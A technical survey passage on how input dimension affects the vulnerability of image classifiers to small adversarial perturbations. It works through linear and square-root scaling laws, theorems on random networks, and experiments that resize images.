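Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the shift as εmd, where m is the average absolute weight, since ‖w‖₁ = md. For a fixed m, the shift grows in proportion to d, while the L∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε. With m = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the shift is 0.01 for 100 coordinates, about 0.3 for 3,072 and about 15 for 150,528. They concluded that even a linear model can have adversarial examples if it has enough inputs, whereas earlier researchers had attributed them to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

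Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this estimate, because weights usually get smaller on average as the number of inputs grows. Standard practice is to initialize each weight at random with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs to its neuron, which keeps the neuron's output at the same scale however many inputs it has. If each input has variance 1 and each weight has variance 1/d, the sum of d independent terms, each a weight times an input, has variance 1.

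For Gaussian weights of this size, the average absolute weight is √(2/π)/√d, or about 0.8/√d. The L1 norm is then about 0.8√d, so the shift is about 0.8ε√d. A 224 by 224 colour image has 49 times as many coordinates as a CIFAR-10 image, but the shift is only 7 times as large.

The disagreement disappears when we account for the margin as well as the shift. If the average weight stays the same while the input gets longer, the typical score also grows. Independent coordinates contribute to an ordinary score with mixed signs and partly cancel, so their sum grows like √d, while the attack's contributions all have the same sign, so their sum grows like d. The shift therefore grows like √d relative to the typical score, just as it does with shrinking weights. The linear law applies instead when the model and its margin stay fixed and the attacker gains access to more coordinates.

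The table shows what a hundredfold increase does in each case when the input coordinates are independent.

| What becomes 100 times larger | Shift at a fixed ε | Typical margin | Smallest successful ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input dimension, with the same average weight | 100 times larger | 10 times larger | 10 times smaller |
| Input dimension, with weights scaled by 1/√d | 10 times larger | unchanged | 10 times smaller |
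| Number of coordinates the attacker controls in one model | 100 times larger | unchanged | 100 times smaller |

An image classifier and a classifier of short feature vectors have different input sizes, so the square-root law is the relevant one for comparing them.

### Worked values for an idealised classifier

Suppose the input coordinates are independent, each with a standard deviation of s, and the weights come from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The score then has a standard deviation of about sσ√d, and the weights have an L1 norm of about 0.8σd. For an input whose score lies one standard deviation from the boundary,

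ε_min / s ≈ σ√d / (0.8σd) = 1 / (0.8√d).

The scale of the weights cancels out, and the left-hand side is the normalised budget. The values below are calculated from this idealised model, not measured.

| Input dimension d | Example | ε_min / s | Shift from the sign step, relative to random ±ε noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,528 | 224 by 224 colour image | 0.3% | 310 times larger |
| 3,072 | CIFAR-10 image | 2.3% | 44 times larger |
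| 768 | embedding with 768 coordinates | 4.5% | 22 times larger |
| 30 | short list of measurements | 23% | 4.4 times larger |

If the scores are Gaussian and centred on the boundary, 68% of inputs lie within one standard deviation of it, so the step size in the table would flip 68% of decisions. Doubling the step would flip 95%. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues give a standard deviation of about 0.2 for their image data on a scale from 0 to 1. With that spread, the required step is about a sixth of an 8-bit level for the large image and slightly more than one level for the CIFAR-10 image.

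The required step depends on how evenly the weight is distributed across the coordinates. If all the weights have the same absolute value, the factor of 0.8 becomes 1 and the required step is a fifth smaller. If only 50 of the 768 weights are nonzero, 50 replaces 768 in the formula and the required step rises from 4.5% to 18% of the spread.

If the weights are independent and random, correlations between coordinates don't change the expected variance of the score, which is σ²s²d. Correlations matter when training aligns the weights with the directions in which the data vary most. The typical margin is then larger relative to the weights, so the attacker needs a larger step.

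An attacker who controls only k of the d coordinates needs ε/s ≈ √d/(0.8k). With 1% of the large image's coordinates, the step has to be 32% of the spread, compared with 0.3% when the attacker controls all of them. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, use similar arithmetic to criticise a 2019 theorem by Shamir and colleagues. They proved that an attacker can fool many networks by changing only a few coordinates, but the theorem doesn't limit how far those coordinates move. If every input coordinate lies between −1 and 1, no weight exceeds 1/√d, and the score is at least 1, then an attacker who changes one coordinate has to move it by at least √d. At d = 150,528, that is 388, far outside the permitted range.

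### Why random noise does so little

Random noise of the same size changes every coordinate by ε, but with a random sign. The contributions ±ε|wᵢ| largely cancel, so the typical shift in the score is ε times the L2 norm of the weights instead of the L1 norm, as for the sign step. In the idealised model, the sign step moves the score 0.8√d times as far as the noise does, which gives the last column of the table.

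At the smallest ε for which the attack succeeds, random signs reach the boundary only if every sign is correct, which has probability 1 in 2^d, or about one in a billion even with 30 coordinates. For a typical random shift to equal the margin, the noise has to be as large as the spread of the data (ε = s), whatever the dimension. A model's tolerance of random noise is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to an attack, and the gap between the two widens as the number of coordinates grows.

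The cancellation also makes noise a poor substitute for adversarial examples in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on MNIST digits with noise added to every pixel. The networks misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples when each pixel's noise was randomly +ε or −ε, and 90.4% when it was drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

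### Trained linear classifiers and attacks that keep the true label

The idealised model assumes random weights, but Vilucchio and colleagues derive exact results for trained weights. Their inputs have d independent Gaussian coordinates, and a true linear rule w* determines the labels. A second linear classifier learns from n examples, with or without adversarial training. The results hold in the limit where n and d grow at a fixed ratio.

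In this limit, the L∞ budget has to shrink like 1/d for an attack to stay between harmless and certain to succeed. Each input coordinate in the paper has a standard deviation of 1/√d, so the budget measured in standard deviations shrinks like 1/√d. The resemblance between the 1/d rate and Goodfellow's linear law therefore comes from the choice of units.

When the classifier is trained in the standard way or with L2 perturbations, an L∞ attack shifts the score by 0.8εd times the root mean square weight, the same as with Gaussian weights. For an L2 attack with the corresponding budget, ε√d, the factor is 1 instead of 0.8, because the attacker can concentrate the change on the largest weights. Simulations with d = 500 agreed well with the formulas.

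The paper's main subject is whether an attack changes the right answer along with the model's answer. A large enough perturbation can turn an input into a real member of another class, in which case the model isn't wrong to change its decision. Vilucchio and colleagues call an attack consistent if it flips the model's decision and leaves the true rule's score unchanged. For a linear rule, the perturbation has to be perpendicular to w*. The attacker can then exploit only the part of the model's weights ŵ that differs from the true rule, and the condition for an L∞ attack becomes

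ε · (smallest value of ‖ŵ − νw*‖₁ over all numbers ν) ≥ |f(x)|.

Suppose the true weights are (1, 1, 1, 1), the model's weights are (1.5, 0.5, 1, 1) and the margin is 0.4. The model's weights have an L1 norm of 4, so an unrestricted attacker needs ε = 0.1. For a consistent attack, the best choice is ν = 1, which leaves a difference of (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0) with an L1 norm of 1, so the attacker needs ε = 0.4. The perturbation (−0.4, 0.4, 0, 0) lowers the model's score by 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, the full margin, without changing the true score.

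In the high-dimensional limit, the restriction multiplies the required step by 1/√(1 − c²), where c is the cosine similarity between the model's weights and the true ones. The factor is 1.15 at c = 0.5, 2.3 at 0.9 and 7.1 at 0.99. If this factor applied to the idealised image classifier above, even a model with c = 0.99 would fail when each coordinate changed by 2.3% of its spread. Better alignment raises the required step, but for any fixed c below 1 the step still shrinks like 1/√d.

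When the true weights can take any value in a continuous range, even the best possible estimator cannot align with them perfectly at any fixed ratio of examples to dimensions, although its error falls as that ratio grows. If the true weights are sparse or take only a few values, enough data can allow exact recovery. A consistent attack must leave the true score exactly unchanged, which is a stricter requirement than keeping the label. The error under consistent attacks is therefore a lower bound on the damage from label-preserving attacks, and the error under unrestricted attacks is an upper bound.

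In the paper's second model, the attacker changes d hidden coordinates, and the classifier reads p features produced by applying a linear map to those coordinates and adding noise. When p is larger than d, some weight directions respond only to the noise. These directions add to the spread of the score, but the attacker can't use them to change it. In this linear setting, extra features don't by themselves make the attack easier, because the attacker still controls only d coordinates.

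### Deep networks before training

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extend the square-root law to deep networks. They prove in Lemma 2 that, for any differentiable loss, an attack of Lp size ε raises the loss, to first order in ε, by ε times the Lq norm of the loss gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. This extends FGSM's predicted increase to every Lp norm, and what remains is to find how the gradient's norm depends on d.

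Theorems 4 and 5 answer it for networks of linear connections and ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The proofs rely on five assumptions:

- Each ReLU lets through half of its inputs, independently of the weights.
- The neurons form layers, and no path through the network visits a layer twice.
- Each weight has mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its neuron, a scheme known as He initialisation.
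- Weights in different layers are independent.
- Different weights at the same neuron are uncorrelated.

Theorem 4 covers fully connected networks trained with a cross-entropy loss. In these networks, a typical gradient coordinate has size proportional to 1/√d, so the gradient's Lq norm scales as d^(1/q − 1/2). The attack budget is set to ε∞ · d^(1/p) to keep the change per coordinate comparable across norms. The product of the gradient norm and the budget therefore grows as √d for every Lp attack, because 1/p + 1/q = 1.

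| Attack norm | Budget | Relevant norm of the gradient | First-order rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | ε∞ | L1, grows like √d | grows like √d |
| L2 | ε∞√d | L2, constant | grows like √d |
| L1 | ε∞d | L∞, shrinks like 1/√d | grows like √d |

Theorem 5 extends the L2 result to any feedforward network that meets the five assumptions. For the other norms, the paths from each input coordinate to the output must also pass through the same pattern of connection counts. Convolutional networks satisfy this symmetry condition except near the edges of the image, so a corollary extends the law to them.

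The number and width of the hidden layers drop out because the initialisation cancels the number of paths. Take a network with d inputs, hidden layers of 100 and 50 neurons, and one output. Each input has 100 × 50 = 5,000 paths to the output. A path's contribution to the gradient has an expected square equal to the product of its weight variances, halved at each ReLU:

(2/d) · (1/2) · (2/100) · (1/2) · (2/50) = 2/(5,000d).

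Contributions from different paths are uncorrelated, so their expected squares add. The total is 5,000 · 2/(5,000d) = 2/d, which does not depend on the hidden widths.

The three assumptions about the weights hold by design when training begins, and the assumption about ReLUs is usually a good approximation. Training can break all four assumptions, so the theorems alone don't prove anything about a trained network. The proofs also don't cover residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output, because the added connections don't follow He initialisation.

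Average pooling also uses weights that differ from the assumed ones, and it makes gradients smaller. A unit that averages four pixels gives each a weight of 1/4, so its weights have an L1 norm of 1. An attacker who moves all four pixels by ε therefore moves the average by only ε. Shrinking all the initial weights would also reduce the gradients, but in a deep network the signal would fade from layer to layer, making training impossible.

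### Random networks are close to linear

Lemma 2 doesn't account for curvature, so a large gradient doesn't prove that a wrong answer lies nearby. For networks with random weights, a series of theorems shows that the decision does flip, at an adversarial example whose L2 distance from the input x is about ‖x‖/√d.

A linear classifier explains this distance. Two random directions in d dimensions have a cosine of around 1/√d, so a random weight vector w gives x a score of around ‖w‖‖x‖/√d. Dividing by ‖w‖ gives the distance to the boundary, about ‖x‖/√d. A change of this length, spread evenly over the coordinates, moves each one by about ‖x‖/d. A typical coordinate has a size of about ‖x‖/√d, so it changes by around 1/√d of its size, as in the idealised model.

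Daniely and Schacham proved the result, up to logarithmic factors, for fully connected ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. The attacker finds the adversarial example by following the gradient in very small steps. They also tested the attack on networks with two to eight layers, trained to separate odd from even MNIST digits. The image vectors had length 28, so the predicted distance was about 1. For most of 1,000 images, the search found an adversarial example within a few units.

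Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that one step is enough to change the sign of a random two-layer network's score. They scale the inputs to length √d, which makes both the score and the length of its gradient about 1, so the attacker has to move a distance of about 1 to change the sign. With a smooth activation function, moving a distance R changes the gradient by only about R/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors. At d = 10,000, that is a change of about 1% over the distance the attacker needs, so the network behaves almost like a linear function. For ReLU networks, the attacker can use the same direction for every input.

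These theorems use steps along the gradient, not along its sign. For a Gaussian gradient, the cosine between the gradient and its vector of signs is about 0.8, so in a region where the network is this close to linear, a sign step of the same L2 length still achieves about 80% of the change in the output.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the one-step result to ReLU networks of any fixed depth. The bound on the relative size of the perturbation still shrinks like 1/√d, but its constant grows exponentially with the number of layers. The proof also requires every layer to be wider than a power of the logarithm of the largest width, with an exponent equal to 240 times the number of hidden layers. No practical network comes close to meeting this condition, so the theorem supports the trend but doesn't give usable numbers.

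The same paper proves that the law fails for extremely deep random networks. If the number of layers is at least d³ and the layers are wide enough, then with probability at least 0.9 the network gives nearly the same output for every input of a given length. An attacker can't change the sign of such an output, but the output also can't be used to distinguish between inputs.

In *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, Montanari and Wu (2022) removed the upper limits on width that earlier proofs had needed, which had left open whether exponentially wide networks might be safer. Their proof covers a broad class of activation functions and requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, the direction the attack moves in, instead of throughout the surrounding region.

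The most recent theorem covers random convolutional networks. Daniely showed in 2025 that these networks have adversarial examples, but at a larger distance than ‖x‖/√d and without a method for finding them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that adversarial examples exist at distance ‖x‖/√d when most input values are not close to zero, and that one gradient step finds one with a probability of at least 0.95. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, widths that don't grow too much from one layer to the next, and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU.

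A simplified version of their argument, in which the attacker follows the gradient continuously, needs three bounds. With high probability:

1. The score is at most a in absolute value.
2. The gradient at the input has a length of at least C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C from the input, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient's length is therefore at least 2C/3 throughout this region. Following the gradient for a distance 2a/C shifts the score by at least (2a/C) · (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips. Neither a nor C grows with the input dimension d, but the length of a typical input grows like √d.

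Networks have random weights only before training, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks remain nearly linear in this way. Montanari and Wu cite a 2022 theorem that trained two-layer ReLU networks are vulnerable if they classify their training data perfectly and were trained on at most √d examples. For a 224 by 224 colour image, that limit is 387 examples.

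## What happens to the required perturbation when dimension is varied

The square-root law is about classifiers trained on inputs of different dimensions, so a direct test needs the same pictures at several sizes and a separate network for each size. Researchers can enlarge small pictures by copying pixels, which adds no detail, or shrink large ones, which removes some. The linear law is about one trained model, so researchers can test it without retraining by letting the attacker change only part of the input.

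### Enlarged images

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged the 32 by 32 images of CIFAR-10 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by duplicating pixels. At the largest size, each original pixel becomes a block of 64 identical ones, and d rises from 3,072 to 196,608. If the square-root law still holds after training, the L1 norm of the loss gradient should be about eight times larger at 256 pixels than at 32.

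The researchers kept the networks as similar as they could, giving each eight convolutional layers and the same number of parameters. A small patch of pixels covers less of the scene in a larger image, so they spaced each convolutional filter's inputs further apart in the larger images. They trained one network for each combination of image size and strength of adversarial training. They then attacked the networks with PGD at an L∞ budget of 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of an 8-bit level, and measured the share of test images whose predicted class changed.

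Without adversarial training, the L1 norm of the gradient on test images grew linearly with √d, and the share of changed predictions rose with it. Accuracy on unmodified images was the same at all four sizes, so lower accuracy does not explain the rise in changed predictions.

The larger images contain only copied pixels, so a linear classifier could treat each block as a single pixel by dividing the original weight equally among the 64 copies. This would leave both the L1 norm of the weights and the smallest successful ε unchanged. Independent random weights of the usual size, by contrast, have an L1 norm eight times larger at 256 pixels. The trained networks followed the pattern of random weights, even though averaging each block would have discarded no information.

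Adversarial training with PGD reduced the slope of the trend and, at the strongest settings, removed it. Accuracy hardly changed until about the point where the dependence on image size had nearly disappeared, then began to fall. At that point, the perturbation budget in training was about 0.0005 on the networks' rescaled inputs, or a fortieth of an 8-bit level. RobustBench's usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is more than 300 times larger, so these results don't show how networks trained at modern budgets depend on image size.

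### Gradients on training and test images

The gradient norm grew with √d only on test images. After about 50 passes through the training data, the norm on the training images was falling and no longer depended on image size, even without adversarial training, while the norm on the test images was rising. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks tend to revert to the gradients they had at initialisation away from their training points.

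Part of the gap may come from the cross-entropy loss. Its gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the right answer, which happens mainly on the training images. A small loss gradient on those images therefore doesn't prove that the model's scores respond less to the input.

Vulnerability also depends on the length of training. At 256 pixels, the loss on test images began to rise after 40 to 50 passes through the training data, while the error rate kept falling. Vulnerability rose with the loss. Stopping when the test loss was lowest gave a network that was less vulnerable but also somewhat less accurate. Two studies of image size could therefore measure different levels of vulnerability only because one trained for longer.

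The experiment also tests the linear approximation behind the law. At 256 pixels per side, the gradient at an unmodified image was on average half as large as the gradient between that image and its adversarial version, so the approximation underestimated the rise in loss by a factor of about two. Vulnerability still increased almost linearly with the gradient norm. The slope was the same for images of up to 128 pixels per side and slightly lower at 256.

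Later work on ImageNet links small gradients to robustness in a much newer architecture. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) trained a Swin Transformer, a type of image network, on unperturbed images with a penalty on the L1 norm of the loss gradient. The paper reports that this penalty achieved 92% of state-of-the-art robust accuracy with 60% of the compute needed for adversarial training with three PGD steps. It doesn't test whether gradients grow with image size.

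### Reduced photographs

Enlarging a CIFAR-10 image adds no fine detail, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues repeated their experiment on about 80,000 ImageNet photographs, 256 pixels per side, which they grouped into 12 broad classes and reduced to smaller sizes. Vulnerability depended on dimension in much the same way. However, adversarial training achieved a better combination of accuracy and robustness on the full-size photographs than on the reduced ones, so shrinking images before classifying them was a poor substitute for adversarial training.

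These experiments date from 2019 and used small networks. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on three datasets. VegSeed contains 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and Food-30 contains 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB contains 17,411 images from ten AI image generators, and the task is to identify which generator produced each one. The researchers reduced every image to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side, so d ranged from 12,288 to 480,000. At each size, they trained four architectures in four ways: without a defence, with adversarial training, with JPEG compression of the input and with denoising, for a total of 192 networks across the three datasets.

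They used PGD under the L2 norm rather than FGSM. They set the perturbation budget too high to constrain the search and stopped each attack at the first misclassification, which gave an estimate of the image's distance from the nearest adversarial example. They report this distance as a mean squared error (MSE), the squared L2 length of the perturbation divided by the input dimension d. They summarize the results with the MSE sufficient to fool the network on 90% of the images it originally classified correctly.

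Under the square-root law, with weights scaled by 1/√d, the L2 distance to the decision boundary doesn't depend on d, so the MSE should fall like 1/d. Increasing the image size from 64 to 400 pixels per side should therefore reduce the MSE 39-fold. The table gives the MSE for two convolutional architectures without a defence, in millionths of the squared pixel range.

| Dataset and network | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 | Fall from 64 to 400 |
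|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-30, ResNet-50 | 13.5 | 4.86 | 2.08 | 1.72 | 8-fold |
| Food-30, EfficientNet | 11.5 | 4.08 | 1.07 | 0.845 | 14-fold |
| ResynthDB, ResNet-50 | 6.93 | 1.92 | 0.0821 | 0.0526 | 132-fold |
| ResynthDB, EfficientNet | 6.36 | 3.52 | 2.27 | 0.758 | 8-fold |
| Prediction, relative to the value at 64 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/39 | 39-fold |

The required MSE falls in every row, but at very different rates. For ResNet-50 on Food-30, the root mean square change per coordinate drops from 0.94 to 0.33 of an 8-bit level, while the law predicts a drop to 0.15. The L2 length of the whole perturbation more than doubles, from 0.41 to 0.91, when it should stay constant. On ResynthDB, the same architecture becomes vulnerable much faster than predicted, mostly because of a 23-fold fall between 128 and 256 pixels.

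The defended networks show a similar spread. On Food-30, the MSE fell by a factor of 6 to 28 across the 12 combinations of convolutional architecture and training method, always less than predicted. On ResynthDB, it fell by a factor of 6 to 342. All four EfficientNets were below the predicted factor of 39, and the other eight convolutional networks were at or above it. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the trend for convolutional networks but not a universal 1/d rate.

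Shrinking a photograph removes detail as well as reducing d, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report that networks for smaller images were typically less accurate. These changes may explain some of the variation. They also suggest that dimension may have a stronger effect when a classifier relies on weak cues. Faint traces left by an image generator are a plausible example, since an equally faint change could mislead a network that depends on them. This doesn't explain why EfficientNet showed only an 8-fold fall on the same images. The study included only one network for each combination of settings, so it can't show how much of the difference would persist if the networks were retrained.

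The paper's headline figures, about 6-fold for Food-30 and over 20-fold for ResynthDB, are smaller than some of those above because they compare the most robust network at each image size. The same comparison gives a 15-fold fall on VegSeed. On ResynthDB, the most robust network is an adversarially trained MobileNet at 64 pixels and a classifier built on a frozen CLIP encoder at 400 pixels. The 342-fold fall is for the adversarially trained MobileNet alone.

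Adversarial training raised the required perturbation but did not remove its dependence on image size. For ResNet-50 on Food-30, it multiplied the required MSE by 23 at 64 pixels and by 33 at 400, but the MSE still fell almost 6-fold between those sizes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had flattened the trend, possibly because they trained with a fixed L∞ budget per pixel at every image size. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead trained on L2 perturbations that stopped at the first error, so their networks never had to withstand a fixed change per pixel.

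These MSE figures can't be converted exactly into values of ε for FGSM. A sign step has to be longer than a step along the gradient to have the same effect, by a factor of about 1.25 if the gradient's coordinates look Gaussian. If that factor were the same at every image size, both attacks would show the same trend. In the enlarged CIFAR-10 images, however, the ratio of the gradient's L1 norm to its L2 norm did not grow in proportion to √d, so the factor probably varies with size. Many of the perturbations are also well below half an 8-bit level and would largely disappear if the attacker saved the image in an ordinary file.

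Targeted attacks also became easier with size. Against the most robust Food-30 networks, forcing a chosen wrong class took on average 3.6 times the MSE of an untargeted attack at 64 pixels and 2.6 times at 400. On ResynthDB, the ratio fell from 3.5 to 2.3 at 128 pixels, then rose to 3.9 at 400. The paper proves that the ratio tends to 1 as d grows, but under assumptions about the data that its measurements give reason to doubt. At 400 pixels, or 480,000 coordinates, the average ratios were still between 2.2 and 3.9.

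### Very small images

In some experiments, robustness first improves as images get larger. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, resized images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They trained undefended networks with similar architectures at each size and measured the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack.

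Robustness generally declined as the images grew. Against FGSM, PGD and a version of FGSM with a random first step, it increased with size among the smallest images before declining. This initial increase did not occur against Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack.

Sun and colleagues suggest that networks overfit when inputs are very small, and note that ordinary accuracy was also lower at those sizes. A loss of detail could have the same effect. If shrinking two digits makes them look alike, the classifier's margins become small relative to its weights, and a small perturbation is enough to change its answer. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues could not have seen this effect in their CIFAR-10 experiment because they never reduced the images below their original size.

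The result for Carlini and Wagner's attack raises the possibility that the peak in robustness for medium-sized images is artificial. FGSM and PGD usually follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, whereas Carlini and Wagner's attack compares the logits directly. If the networks for medium-sized images were so confident that their loss gradients vanished, FGSM and PGD would have overestimated their robustness. Sun and colleagues did not check for this in the image-size experiment, but when they varied the amount of training data, they found that confidence approached its maximum and gradients vanished as the dataset grew. They interpreted this as real robustness, but the attacks could instead have failed in the way Croce and Hein later found.

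### One network with part of its input open

Training a new network for each image size changes the weights and margins as well as d. Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, avoided this by keeping the network fixed and restricting PGD to a subspace of its input, such as a subset of the pixels. They had in mind attackers who control only some of a model's inputs, or only one of several types of input, such as the image in a system that also reads text.

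They tested models for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and plotted the attack's success rate against ε for subspaces of different sizes. A smaller subspace needs a larger ε, so the original curves are far apart. Under an L∞ limit, the curves nearly coincide when ε is multiplied by the fraction of dimensions open to the attacker. Under an L2 limit, they nearly coincide when ε is multiplied by the square root of that fraction. If k of the d dimensions are open, the success rate for an Lp attack therefore depends mainly on

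ε · (k/d)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For a linear classifier, the formula follows from the norms of the weights on the open coordinates. If these coordinates are typical, their weights have k/d of the full L1 norm, which determines the L∞ budget, and √(k/d) of the full L2 norm, which determines the L2 budget.

Suppose a linear classifier has 500 inputs, every weight is either 0.02 or −0.02, and the margin is 0.1. The attacker can change either all 500 inputs or only 50.

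| | All 500 open | 50 open | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm of the open weights | 10 | 1 | |
| Smallest L∞ budget | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 times |
| L2 norm of the open weights | 0.447 | 0.141 | |
| Smallest L2 budget | 0.224 | 0.707 | 3.2 times |
| Change per open coordinate, either attack | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 times |

When the attack can change only a tenth as many coordinates, each one has to move ten times as far. The perturbation's L∞ norm therefore grows by a factor of 10, but its L2 norm grows by a factor of only √10 because fewer coordinates contribute to it.

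The rule doesn't extend to L1 budgets. For p = 1, the exponent 1/q is zero, so the formula predicts that restricting the attacker to fewer coordinates makes no difference. But in a linear model, an L1 attacker puts the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest weight, and that weight is usually smaller when there are fewer coordinates to choose from. With Gaussian weights, the largest of 500 is typically about 1.3 times as large as the largest of 50, so an attacker restricted to 50 of 500 coordinates needs about 30% more budget.

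The required step also depends on which coordinates the attacker can change. An attacker who can pick the 50 most influential coordinates needs a smaller step than the formula predicts, while one limited to the blank border of an image may need a much larger one. The valid range of pixel values also limits the attack. If an attack on a whole image needs a change of one 8-bit level per coordinate, an attack on 1/255 of the coordinates, or about 590 in a 224 by 224 colour image, would need the full range from black to white. Even with more coordinates than that, many pixels would reach the end of their range before completing the step.

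Within these limits, Godfrey and colleagues' measurements match the theory most closely. They test the linear law for a fixed model.

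## Whether dimension itself is the cause

Smaller perturbations are generally enough to fool a classifier on larger images, but researchers disagree about why. Some attribute this to the geometry of high-dimensional data, which would affect every classifier. Others attribute it to the weights that training happens to produce, in which case a different classifier for the same images could avoid the problem.

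### Why most points lie near a boundary

Concentration of measure is the tendency of points in a high-dimensional space to lie close to any region that takes up half of it. About 10% of the surface of an ordinary sphere of radius 1 lies within 0.1 of the equator, compared with more than 99% for the equivalent sphere in 1,000 dimensions. This is because the squares of a point's d coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate, including height above the equator, is typically about 1/√d in size.

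The isoperimetric inequality extends this result to boundaries of any shape. If a region covers at least half the sphere, widening it by ε makes it cover at least as much as a half-sphere widened by ε. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, turn this into a bound that holds for every classifier. If a classifier assigns a class to at most half the sphere, the wrong answers for that class cover the rest, so almost every point is near one. For a random member of the class, the classifier is either wrong already or gives a wrong answer within a distance ε, with probability at least

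1 − V · √(π/8) · e^(−(d−1)ε²/2),

where V is the highest density of the class relative to a uniform spread. For V = 2, d = 150,528 and ε = 0.01, the probability is at least 99.9%.

Images with pixels between 0 and 1 lie in a cube instead. For an L2 budget of ε, the corresponding probability is at least

1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε),

where U is again the highest density of the class. This version includes a correction by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who found a typo in the published theorem. If a class fills half the cube evenly, then U = 2, and at least 98.6% of its members are within an L2 distance of 1 from a wrong answer. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, that distance is about two thirds of an 8-bit level per coordinate.

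The bound for the cube doesn't include the input dimension d. At a fixed L2 distance, the change per coordinate shrinks like 1/√d. The square-root law predicts the same rate from the weights, so measuring the rate can't show which explanation is right.

The theorem guarantees much less for gradient-sign attacks, because it gives the same ε for an L∞ budget as for an L2 budget, and an L∞ budget of 1 already covers the whole pixel range. For example, a classifier's answer might depend only on whether one pixel exceeds 0.5. If that pixel is equally likely to take any value, changing the answer requires an average change of 0.25 to the pixel, however many other pixels the image has. Shafahi and colleagues derive a tighter bound for classes that receive a small share of the cube, as at least one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes must. If such a class is spread evenly over a thousandth of the cube, the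 bound guarantees that 58% of its members are within 0.1 of a wrong answer, which is still 25 levels per pixel.

Concentration also means that a typical point can be close to an error even when errors are rare. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained networks to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. If a network in 500 dimensions misclassifies one millionth of the inner sphere, the isoperimetric inequality implies that the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about 0.2, less than the 0.3 gap between the spheres. Ordinary testing can miss errors this rare. According to *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues found confidently misclassified points in more than 60 dimensions even when a network made no mistakes on a huge validation set.

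A robust classifier for these data nevertheless exists. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) notes that the two classes are perfectly separable, and a rule that compares a point's length with 1.15 tolerates any change shorter than 0.15. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also obtains a near-perfect robust classifier by linking points that are less than a set distance apart, which joins the inner sphere's points into one large cluster and leaves the outer sphere's points isolated. Geometry explains why a small set of errors is close to most points, but not why trained networks make those errors.

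### Real image classes fill tiny volumes

Shafahi and colleagues' bound requires each class to be fairly spread out. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is "concentrated", meaning that nearly all of it lies in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with d. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prefer the term "localised" to avoid confusion with concentration of measure.

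A point stays correctly classified under every change of length ε only if it lies at least ε inside the region the classifier assigns to its class. Even if that region were an entire ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, the safe points would form a ball of radius 1 − ε, which has only (1 − ε)^d of the volume. For d = 3,072 and ε = 0.01, that is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. A class can still fit into such a small space if its members are similar enough.

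Pal and his co-authors prove that a robust classifier exists if the classes occupy small volumes that are also well separated. The separation is needed because two classes might otherwise occupy the same small region. In one of their examples, the first class lies around a point on a sphere, at distances spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the second class covers the rest of the sphere. A flat cut at distance 0.1 separates the two, and only 10% of the first class lies within 0.01 of the cut. Shafahi and colleagues' bound gives no information here because the density of the first class has no upper limit.

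Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how much space real image classes occupy. For each class, they aligned a box with the directions in which its images vary and made it just large enough to contain them all. They express the box's volume as e^(−λd), so a larger λ means a smaller box. The first two numeric columns in the table are their averages over classes, and the other columns are calculated from those averages. The typical side is the geometric mean of the box's side lengths, as a share of the pixel range.

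| Dataset | λ, 32 pixels per side | λ, 96 pixels per side | Typical side of the box, 32 → 96 | Root mean square change at which the bound starts to apply, 32 → 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 | 0.45 → 0.05 | 0.50 → 0.96 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 0.44 → 0.10 | 0.51 → 0.85 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 | 0.28 → 0.07 | 0.64 → 0.93 |

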